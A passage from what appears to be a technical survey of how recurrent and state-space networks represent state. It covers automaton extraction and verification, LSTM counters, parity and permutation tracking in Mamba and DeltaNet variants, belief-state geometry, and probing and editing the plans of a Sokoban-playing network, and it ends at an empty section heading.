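| Method | Pairs with a violation found | Average time | Average length of the violating sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extracting an automaton first, then checking it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Checking during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Checking during extraction was fast and found short violations, but random sampling found more. Checking during extraction found nothing in 29 pairs, at least 13 of which did contain a violation. Its advantage is that short violations are easier to diagnose, and a loop in the automaton can reveal a whole family of errors. In one network, the violating sequence was *abcee*, and repeating *abce* up to 100 times gave a violation every time. Similar searches found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

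Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, which could help with tracing an epidemic. The networks were about 99% accurate on average. In every case the method found, usually in under a second, that the network accepted a pair of people who had never met. The automata it used had only two states, so they were crude models of the networks. They were still enough to find faults, because the method confirms each fault on the network itself. Proving that a network has no faults would require an over-approximation, an automaton that accepts at least everything the network accepts.

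### Automata with intervals instead of symbols

L\* needs a finite set of input symbols, but many networks take real numbers as input. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use automata whose moves are labelled with intervals, such as "any number from 0 to 10". They arrange recorded runs into a tree, then merge states whose hidden vectors point in similar directions and whose outputs agree. When two moves merge, the new move gets an interval that covers both of the old ones. Each state also stores a box containing all its recorded hidden vectors.

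This widening guarantees that the automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted, so it over-approximates the recorded runs but not necessarily all the network's runs. For example, if no recorded input to the parity network contained a 1, the automaton would have no transition for 1 and would reject every sequence containing a 1, including those the network accepts. Slimi and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Recording more runs makes it less likely but can't exclude it, which is why Jacoby and colleagues prove bounds on the network itself.

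In tests on the Tomita grammars and a version with real-valued inputs, the automata had one to four states and agreed completely with the networks on the test sequences. The real-valued version is easier than it sounds, since only the sign of each number between −10 and 10 matters. The user also has to divide the inputs into classes beforehand, which brings back the problem of a partition fixed in advance. The method can detect some bad divisions. If two recorded runs have inputs in the same classes at every step but get different outputs, the division is too coarse.

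### From a network to a Python program

A table of moves becomes unwieldy when there are many states, even if a short rule generates it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond such tables with MIPS, which converts a small network into a Python program.

1. Search for the smallest network that answers a large test batch perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
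3. Cluster the recorded hidden states and label the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
4. Write the network's update and output as tables over these labels, and search for simple formulas that fit the tables.
5. Insert the formulas into a program that loops over the inputs.

For instance, hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal $1.5k + 0.2$ for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace them with these whole numbers.

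After the network learned to add two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which encoded an output bit and a carry bit. The program MIPS extracted takes input bits $x$ and $y$ and the previous carry $c$. It outputs $x \oplus y \oplus c$, which is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two are 1. This is the usual method of adding with a carry, and MIPS recovered it without any examples of human code.

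MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time of the experiment in January 2024, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark left out any task that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate applies only to networks that already worked. MIPS could handle addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

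Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the tables, so no simple formula fitted. The networks that output the most frequent number so far stored continuous quantities, which MIPS can't convert, instead of discrete states.

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, to show that the extracted addition program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no test batch could establish. The proof does not cover the network the program came from, which could still make a mistake on an input outside the test batch, so anyone who needs the guarantee would have to run the program instead.

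## Counters and state tracking: from LSTMs to state-space language models

Some tasks, such as checking balanced parentheses, need an unlimited count instead of a fixed set of discrete states. An LSTM can keep such a count in one entry of its memory cell, which follows $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$. Suppose that the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are always 1, and that the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is +1 when the network reads an *a* and −1 when it reads a *b*. Then

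$$c_t = (\text{number of } a\text{'s so far}) - (\text{number of } b\text{'s so far})$$

Both sides are 0 at the start, and each new symbol changes both by the same amount, so the relation holds after every sequence.

A gate is the output of a sigmoid function, which approaches 1 without reaching it. If the forget gate is 0.999, each contribution to the cell shrinks by 0.1% per step, and about 37% of it is left after 1,000 steps. The count becomes inaccurate much sooner. The table shows the effect on strings of the form $a^n b^n$ ($n$ *a*'s followed by $n$ *b*'s), for which the count should end at 0.

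| $n$ | Cell after the *a*'s | Cell after the *b*'s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.96 | −0.10 |
| 23 | 22.75 | −0.52 |
| 100 | 95.2 | −9.1 |
| 1,000 | 632 | −400 |

The *a*'s come earlier, so by the end they have shrunk more than the *b*'s. The error is close to $n^2/1000$ for small $n$, and a readout that accepts any value within half a unit of 0 fails from $n = 23$. To get as far as $n = 256$, the forget gate would have to be above about 0.99999. That is possible on real hardware, because in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 17. (Even then, the counter stops at about 16.8 million, where adding 1 no longer changes a 32-bit number.)

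### Which networks can count

The LSTM can count because its forget and input gates are independent, so it can keep the whole old value and still add to it. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows that a GRU cannot do this. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate, so keeping all of the old state leaves no weight for the candidate. The entries of its state, like those of a plain tanh network, also stay between −1 and 1, so with finite precision a single entry can only count up to some bound. A plain ReLU network can count, but it needs two units per counter, one for the *a*'s and one for the *b*'s. A single ReLU unit can't go below zero, so on *baa* it would stay at 0 after the *b* and end at 2 instead of 1.

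To test whether training produces these counters, Weiss and colleagues trained 10-unit LSTMs and GRUs on the languages $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$ until the networks made no errors on held-out examples.

| Language | Longest $n$ in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 100 | Correct up to $n = 256$ | Accepts one *b* too many from $n = 39$; rejects correct strings from $n = 199$ |
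| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 50 | Correct up to $n = 100$ | Accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$; rejects correct strings from $n = 64$ |

Plots of the LSTM's cells showed one entry rising and falling as a counter for $a^n b^n$, and two entries doing so for $a^n b^n c^n$. The GRU's states had no such clear pattern. The held-out examples did not expose the GRU's errors within the training range, probably because the incorrect strings had independently chosen lengths that rarely differed by just one.

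Beyond $n = 256$, the LSTM rejected $a^n b^n$ and accepted $a^n b^{n+1}$ instead. A leaking forget gate would have caused the opposite error, since a count that has shrunk needs fewer *b*'s to return to 0. Weiss and colleagues mention a more likely cause, that the steps up were slightly larger than the steps down. A difference of 0.002 would add up to half a unit by $n = 250$. The exact relation therefore holds for an idealised LSTM with perfect gates, and the trained network only approximates it.

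### Single cells in language models

Researchers had already seen cells of this kind in networks that were not trained to count. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next newline, so it tracked the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or inside the condition of an "if" statement. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training carried error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it developed on shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

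They also found cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, and described these cells as nearly perfect integrators. That threshold is too low to support the description. A gate of exactly 0.9 would leave about three parts in 100 billion of the original value after 230 steps. Retaining half would require a gate of 0.997.

A cell's activity doesn't show whether the network depends on that cell. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested for this dependence in subject-verb agreement, which Giulianelli and colleagues had studied with probes. They set each unit's activity to zero in turn in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. The network passed a test sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

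Removing either of two units had an exceptional effect. Unit 988 mattered only when the subject was singular, and unit 776 only when it was plural.

| Sentence | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets… | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet… | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets… | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
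| The boys near the car kindly greet… | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| Sentences from real text | 776 | 93.9% | 75.3% |

On short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit did not lower accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. Removing unit 988 did not lower accuracy by that much on sentences from real text either, so an experiment that used only sentences from real text would have missed the unit's role.

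The two units store grammatical number the way the counter stores a total. Each unit's input gate opens at the subject and then closes, while its forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. A third unit, 1150, seems to control these gates. Its activity is positive from the subject to the verb, even across an intervening clause, and its unusually strong weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker, because removing it alone had no exceptional effect. Accuracy fell on sentences with a noun between subject and verb when Lakretz and colleagues removed it together with the other units that track syntax.

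Ten more units encode the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. This explains why the network can still handle short sentences without unit 776 or 988. It may also explain some of the network's errors, since the two long-range units nearly always encoded the correct number even when the network's answer was wrong. Lakretz and colleagues replicated the key findings in networks trained from other starting weights.

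### Linear recurrences and parity

An LSTM's gates depend on its previous hidden state, so it must process a text one step at a time. Many newer language models avoid this with a linear update,

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $B$ depend only on the current input. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the update unrolls into a sum:

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{j+1})\,B(x_j)$$

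Computers can evaluate this sum in parallel, which makes training on long texts much faster. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent large models from the Kimi team, NVIDIA and Tencent use layers of this type, such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. These models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with transformer attention layers. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) lists four earlier releases with state-space or similar recurrent layers: Jamba, Falcon-Mamba, RecurrentGemma and Zamba.

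The speed comes at a price, which already shows up in the parity task. A linear network can track parity with a single number:

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1, \quad a(0) = 1, \quad a(1) = -1$$

The state is 1 after an even number of ones and −1 after an odd number. In Mamba and Mamba-2, however, $A$ is diagonal and its entries lie between 0 and 1. If such a network reads only ones, each entry of its state follows $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$ with fixed $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is below 1, the entry moves steadily towards $b/(1-a)$, and with finite precision it eventually stops changing. If $a$ is 1, the entry grows by $b$ at every step until the number format can no longer represent the change. The correct answer keeps alternating, so the network must fail at some input length.

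This argument covers one layer. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that adding any finite number of layers does not help if every eigenvalue of every $A$ is real and non-negative. They credit the diagonal case to Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*.

The theorem applies to strings of unlimited length, so a network can still do well on short ones. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained networks to track parity or count modulo 3 on strings of 16 symbols. The table gives one Mamba network's accuracy on each task for longer strings.

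| Length | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.696 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.611 | 0.571 |

Five plain recurrent networks scored 1.000 on both tasks at all four lengths. The Mamba network had evidently learned a method that worked for 16 symbols but did not track the state.

### When the order of events matters

Unlike parity, the result of a series of swaps depends on their order. If a text describes swaps among five balls in a row, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5", finding where a given ball ends up requires combining the permutations in the right order. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) argue in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can't do this for texts of every length.

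The proof uses the unrolled sum. If the matrices are diagonal, their product reduces to products of ordinary numbers, which a circuit of constant depth can compute. Such a circuit can also compute powers of one fixed matrix, as in S4. These networks can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve. Combining permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹, a class which contains TC⁰, so the networks cannot do it if the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

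Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers each architecture needed for 90% accuracy on a closely related problem with 60 permutations. One layer was enough at every length they tried for a plain recurrent network and for a linear network with unrestricted, input-dependent matrices. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The same happened on another problem that depends on order but is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not explain all of the difficulty. These networks may be unable to express a solution even though one exists in TC⁰, or they may fail to learn it.

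The theorem restricts what a language model can do in a single pass. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, because it then reads the current positions of the balls from its own text.

### Negative eigenvalues and rotations

The remedy of Grazzi and colleagues for parity is a small change to the formula. Where Mamba uses an entry $s$ between 0 and 1, they use $2s - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1. They make a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear network whose matrices have the form

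$$A = I - \beta k k^\top$$

with a vector $k$ of length 1. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The original DeltaNet keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the modified one lets it reach 2, where $A$ becomes a reflection. For example, if $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 2$, then $A$ swaps the two entries of the state. So one such matrix can perform any single swap.

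They trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, original | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, modified | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.017 | 0.314 |
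| DeltaNet, modified | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba improves less on arithmetic because arithmetic requires more than negative entries. With only real eigenvalues, the state can at most alternate between two values in the long run when the same input symbol repeats, but counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three. A 120° rotation produces such a cycle, and two successive reflections can produce that rotation.

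Grazzi and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with this change. These performed about as well as the originals on general text, and the modified DeltaNet was better at predicting code and mathematics. But no model they tested learned to track arbitrary permutations of five objects. Every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30, even though the training sequences had 32 symbols.

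A permutation of five objects can take four swaps, but DeltaNet performs only one per symbol. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies several of these matrices for each symbol. With $m$ matrices, one layer can handle permutations that move up to $m + 1$ objects, but the computation for the recurrence grows in proportion to $m$. In the paper's tests, networks with more matrices per symbol also stayed accurate further beyond the training length of 128. RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, uses matrices like DeltaNet's.

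In Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues instead rotate each pair of state entries by an angle that depends on the current input, which is equivalent to making the state complex-valued. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) compares versions of the model on a scale where 0 is again the score for guessing, but a perfect score is 100.

| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic |
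|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |

A fixed rotation turns the state by the same angle for a zero as for a one, so it counts symbols instead of ones. Input-dependent rotations of a plane are still limited because turning by 90° and then by 120° gives the same result as the reverse, whereas the order of swaps can matter. To track swaps, *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection to the update, and reports better results than standard Mamba-3 on permutations of five objects and on a shell game.

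### An exact automaton under a failing network

The theorems describe what a network can do with some choice of weights, but training may not find those weights. DeltaProduct-style networks often fit sequences of the training length but fail on longer ones. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) traces the failure to the term $B(x_t)$, which adds new input to the state. Tracking a permutation requires only the product of the matrices, so this term is unnecessary for that task.

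In the parity network, for example, it could cause wrong answers on long strings. Suppose training leaves the network adding 0.01 to its state for every zero. A state of −1 reaches −0.6 after 40 zeros, and its sign still gives the right answer, so a test on strings of 40 symbols would never reveal the problem. After 101 zeros, the state is 0.01 and its sign is wrong.

When the additive term was set to zero after training, with no other change, 18 of 20 networks tracked the state exactly on longer sequences in tasks based on parity and three groups of permutations. In another experiment, training started from an exact solution without the additive term, but the term grew and ruined performance on long sequences. This is a rare case in which knowing the structure of the state led directly to a repair. The repair depends on the task not needing the additive term, which a language model uses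 to take in new words.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) uses a task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which networks are trained on records of Python sessions that only occasionally show a variable's value. The modified DeltaNet learned to track the variables, but transformers did not. The paper also describes a limit that negative eigenvalues do not remove. If the changes are random, the network has to track probabilities and, after each observation, divide them by their total so that they add up to 1 again. This division is not a linear operation, and without it the numbers shrink exponentially. If each observation has a probability of one half, 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero after about 150 observations.

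### Reading the state of Mamba

Researchers who study transformers often start from the attention weights, which show how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) points out that state-space models have no such weights to inspect, because information passes through the hidden state. One can calculate an equivalent, however. In Mamba-2, the output of a layer at step $t$ is $C_t^\top h_t$, and the unrolled sum then gives the weight of an earlier input $x_j$ as

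$$w_{tj} = (\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{j+1})\;\gamma_j\;C_t^\top B_j$$

Here $\alpha$ is the decay factor at each step, and $\gamma_j$ is how strongly the layer writes $x_j$ into its state. The match between $C_t$ and $B_j$ corresponds to the match between query and key in a transformer.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) applies this idea to small Mamba models trained on a recall task. The model reads pairs of keys and values and must later produce the value for a given key. Projecting the hidden state, which looked like noise, onto the vocabulary gave a readable table of which value belongs to which key. A short convolution before the recurrence shifts each key one position forward, so the layer can store it together with the value that follows. When a query arrives, the layer compares it with the stored keys and outputs the matching value. This result comes from small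 models on an artificial task, and a state that holds the content of ordinary text may not be as easy to read this way.

Ablation and activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another, also carry over from transformers. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* uses these methods to study a "state sink" in Mamba models. At boundary tokens, such as a newline or the marker that opens a text, a gate called Δ has disproportionately high values. A large Δ makes the layer forget more of its old state and write the current token more strongly, so these tokens partly reset the memory. The paper finds that the units responsible in Mamba-2 have no unique location, and warns against labelling the most active units as *the* circuit.

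Steering, which changes a model's activity to improve its output, also works on Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steered models consistently scored higher than unmodified ones. A redesigned version, Stable-Mamba, scored best, but it combines several changes that the researchers did not test separately, so the gain can't confirm their explanation of any single change.

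## Beliefs and plans carried in the hidden state

The input fully determines parity and the positions of swapped balls. More often, a sequence gives only partial evidence about what produces it, and a network can at best track probabilities. The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden causes, given the observations so far.

To predict a whole sequence well, a network has to retain more than the odds of the next symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. If a network starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01, the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the 0 may be the random bit, followed by 0, or the fixed 0, followed by 1. But if the next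 symbol is 0 in both cases, the sequence 010 always continues with 0, and 100 always continues with 1. A network with the same hidden state after 01 and 10 would make the same prediction after that next 0 and get at least one of the two cases wrong.

The hidden state is the network's only record of the past, so it has to preserve every difference between pasts that will affect a later prediction. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield that makes this precise for recurrent networks that predict as well as possible. Trained networks only come close to optimal prediction, so researchers need experiments to find out whether these networks keep belief states, and in what form.

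### One Bayes update

Suppose that a process has two hidden causes, A and B. A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit a 0. After each symbol, the current cause persists with probability 0.9. If A and B are equally likely at first and a 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.727$$

The cause may then switch, so the probability that A produces the next symbol is $0.9 \times 0.727 + 0.1 \times 0.273 \approx 0.682$. The next symbol is therefore a 1 with probability about 0.64.

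If $p$ is the probability of A before a symbol and $p'$ the probability before the next one, the general rule is

$$p' = 0.1 + 0.8\,\frac{0.8p}{0.3 + 0.5p} \;\text{ after a 1}, \qquad p' = 0.1 + 0.8\,\frac{0.2p}{0.7 - 0.5p} \;\text{ after a 0}$$

Starting from even odds, the sequence 10 leads to $p = 0.404$ and 01 leads to 0.505, so a network that only counted the ones would lose accuracy. The value of $p$ approaches about 0.851 under an endless run of 1s and about 0.134 under an endless run of 0s. Both formulas increase with $p$, so a belief that starts between these two values stays between them whatever the input, which makes these bounds an inductive invariant of the belief.

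A network that tracks beliefs needs a fixed map $\varphi$ from hidden states to belief states. Write $b_t$ for the correct belief after $t$ symbols and $U$ for Bayes' rule. The relation to test has two parts:

$$\varphi(h_t) = b_t, \qquad \varphi(F(h, x)) = U(\varphi(h), x)$$

If the starting state maps to the correct starting belief and the second equation holds for every reachable state and permitted input, then the first equation holds after every sequence, as with the LSTM's count. The experiments below check these equations approximately, on a limited set of sequences.

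### Belief geometry in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested the first equation in transformers, which are not recurrent. Their main process, Mess3, is a three-cause version of the example above. Each cause persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol with probability 0.85. A belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, so the beliefs that sequences can produce form a fractal.

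They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, recorded 64 activations from its final layer for every input, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct beliefs. The regression's output reproduced the fractal. A flexible enough regression could produce almost any picture, so they ran two controls. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs had a similar error on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

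A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, whereas distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols. For this process, the regression worked on the activations of all layers together but not on any single layer.

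Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. Each network had four layers of 64 units and learned to predict sequences of eight symbols. As well as Mess3, they used three processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A predictor can still track these with a short vector $\eta$, which it updates after each symbol $x$ by

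$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

For Mess3, $\eta$ holds the three probabilities, each matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving between causes while emitting $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For the other processes, the matrices can contain negative numbers, and $\eta$ need not be a probability distribution over causes. In the Bloch Walk process, the best prediction depends on two numbers, $u$ and $v$. The four symbols have probabilities $0.25 \pm 0.069u$ and $0.25 \pm 0.069v$.

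The title includes the word "quantum" because a single quantum bit could generate the Bloch Walk. The Moon process, also studied in the paper, has no finite quantum model. The networks themselves are not quantum, since they only need to store a few ordinary numbers.

Riechers and colleagues regressed the correct vectors on the activations of all four layers together. They compared the angle between each pair of correct vectors with the angle between the corresponding pair predicted by the regression. For the LSTM and the transformer, these angles agreed almost perfectly on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, with $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1. Plain networks and GRUs also represented the correct vectors, but untrained networks gave poor fits.

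The beliefs of a classical model that remembers only the last three symbols, tested as a rival explanation, matched the activations much less well, with $R^2$ between 0.36 and 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and the Moon process. But this is a weak comparison, because once three symbols have arrived, the classical model's belief about the Bloch Walk is a list of 63 zeros and a single 1, which could hardly resemble a smooth disc of values for $u$ and $v$. A hidden Markov model fitted to the data would have been a harder test.

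The experiment also tests only sequences of up to eight symbols. Nearly all of them must have appeared in training, because there are only 87,380 such Bloch Walk sequences and each recurrent network trained on about 512 million samples. A network that has the right geometry over eight symbols could still lose it by the hundredth.

Within that range, the results for recurrent networks are also evidence about the update map. In a plain network or a GRU, the activations of all four layers are the entire hidden state, and one update turns the state after seven symbols into the state after eight. If the regression is accurate at both lengths, that update must have approximately followed Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues showed only that transformers represent the beliefs, and they note that they did not test how transformers compute them.

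Neither team changed the activations to see whether the predictions would change accordingly. Good predictions require information about the beliefs, but a network could use it in a nonlinear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. One could test whether a trained network uses the linear form by moving its state from one belief to another along the directions found by the regression, then checking whether all its later predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

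### Agents that learn within an episode

In the two-cause example, the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 never change, so training can store them in the weights. In meta-learning, each episode has its own unknown quantities, such as the bias of a coin. The network has to estimate them during the episode with its weights fixed, so it must store what it learns in the hidden state.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of random reward. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and every task had a known best strategy. For example, if every combination of probabilities for a three-sided die is equally likely at the start, and a side has come up $k$ times in $n$ throws, the best prediction gives that side a probability of $(k+1)/(n+3)$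 on the next throw, so the belief state amounts to three counts. In the bandit tasks, the best strategy rates each source by its Gittins index, which combines the expected reward with the value of learning more about the source.

After training, the LSTMs' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the best strategies. Ten training runs with different starting weights all converged to the same behaviour.

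Mikulik and colleagues then ran the LSTM and the Bayes-optimal agent on the same inputs to compare their internal states. They trained one small network to map the LSTM's states to the Bayes-optimal states, and another to do the reverse. The first network produced states close to the correct ones, and the outputs calculated from those states were close to the LSTM's own. The relation $\varphi(h_t) = b_t$ therefore held approximately on the sampled episodes.

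The opposite map, from the Bayes-optimal agent's states to the LSTM's, was often inaccurate. Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts, so the agent is in the same state after both. The LSTM may be in a different state after each, and no map can send one state to two. Mikulik and colleagues think that the LSTM retains more information than it needs, which training does nothing to discourage. The extra information need not harm its predictions.

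In the bandit tasks, even untrained LSTMs had states that mapped closely onto the Bayes-optimal ones, which weakens Mikulik and colleagues' evidence about the states. An untrained network with many units tends to reach a different state after every input history, and a flexible map can then compute the counts from that state. Mikulik and colleagues used maps with three hidden layers. Riechers and colleagues allowed only a linear map, which failed on their untrained networks, so their control gives better evidence that training created the encoding.

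A network can also follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still predict badly in a new situation. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty. Suppose a new cause that emits only 1s replaces A and B. A predictor built for A and B raises its probability for A to 0.851 and no further, so it gives the next 1 a probability of only about 0.73, even after a million 1s in a row. The belief stays within its proven bounds throughout, but those bounds apply to the update rule and don't show whether the rule suits the world.

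### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

A hidden state can also hold an agent's future moves. The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It has three LSTM layers, each with a grid of memory cells that lines up with the board and holds 32 numbers per square. All the layers update three times per move. Training is model-free, meaning the network learns only from rewards, without a game simulator or a search procedure.

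Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of linear probe on the memory cells. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". The correct labels come from the rest of the game. Probes given only the 32 numbers at a single square did far better than probes given the raw board, so they must have been using information that the network had computed.

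Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on a set of hard levels. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the player probe had 72.3. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, which suits a task where most answers are "never". The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

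This doesn't show that the network carries the plan from move to move, since it might work out a new one from the board each time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network with no hidden state works out its plan anew at each step. On easier levels, a probe read its box moves with an F1 score of 84.5, but the plan did not improve from one step to the next. The recurrent network's plan does improve while the board stays the same, which is only possible if the hidden state carries something over between steps.

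### Editing the plan

To test whether the plan guides the player, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, one for editing the player's route and one for editing a box's route. Every level has a short route, which the network takes without intervention, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The table compares the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route with the percentage after adding random vectors of similar size.

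| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the player away from it. Their success also varied widely between sets. But the probes' vectors did much better in every row, and in examples of the edited states, the probe decodes a new plan along the long route.

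Taufeeque and colleagues made a stricter test on about 24,000 positions from hard levels, where they needed a more precise edit. If $w$ is the probe's vector for the desired direction, they changed the state to

$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - w \cdot h)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$. They also set the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero. With the box probe, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The network often ignored an edit that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without such a dead end. However, three attempts are also more likely to succeed than one.

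Edits with the player probe succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, far below the rates that Bush and colleagues found. The levels may explain most of the difference. On the hand-built levels, the player could reach the boxes by either route without changing what happened to them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from further experiments that the player's route is secondary to the box plan. On a hard level, a new route for the player will often conflict with that plan.

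The network usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped. The edits changed the state only at the current square, so information about the old plan remained at the others. The encoded plan therefore influences the moves, but the network keeps revising it.

### Extra computation before the first move

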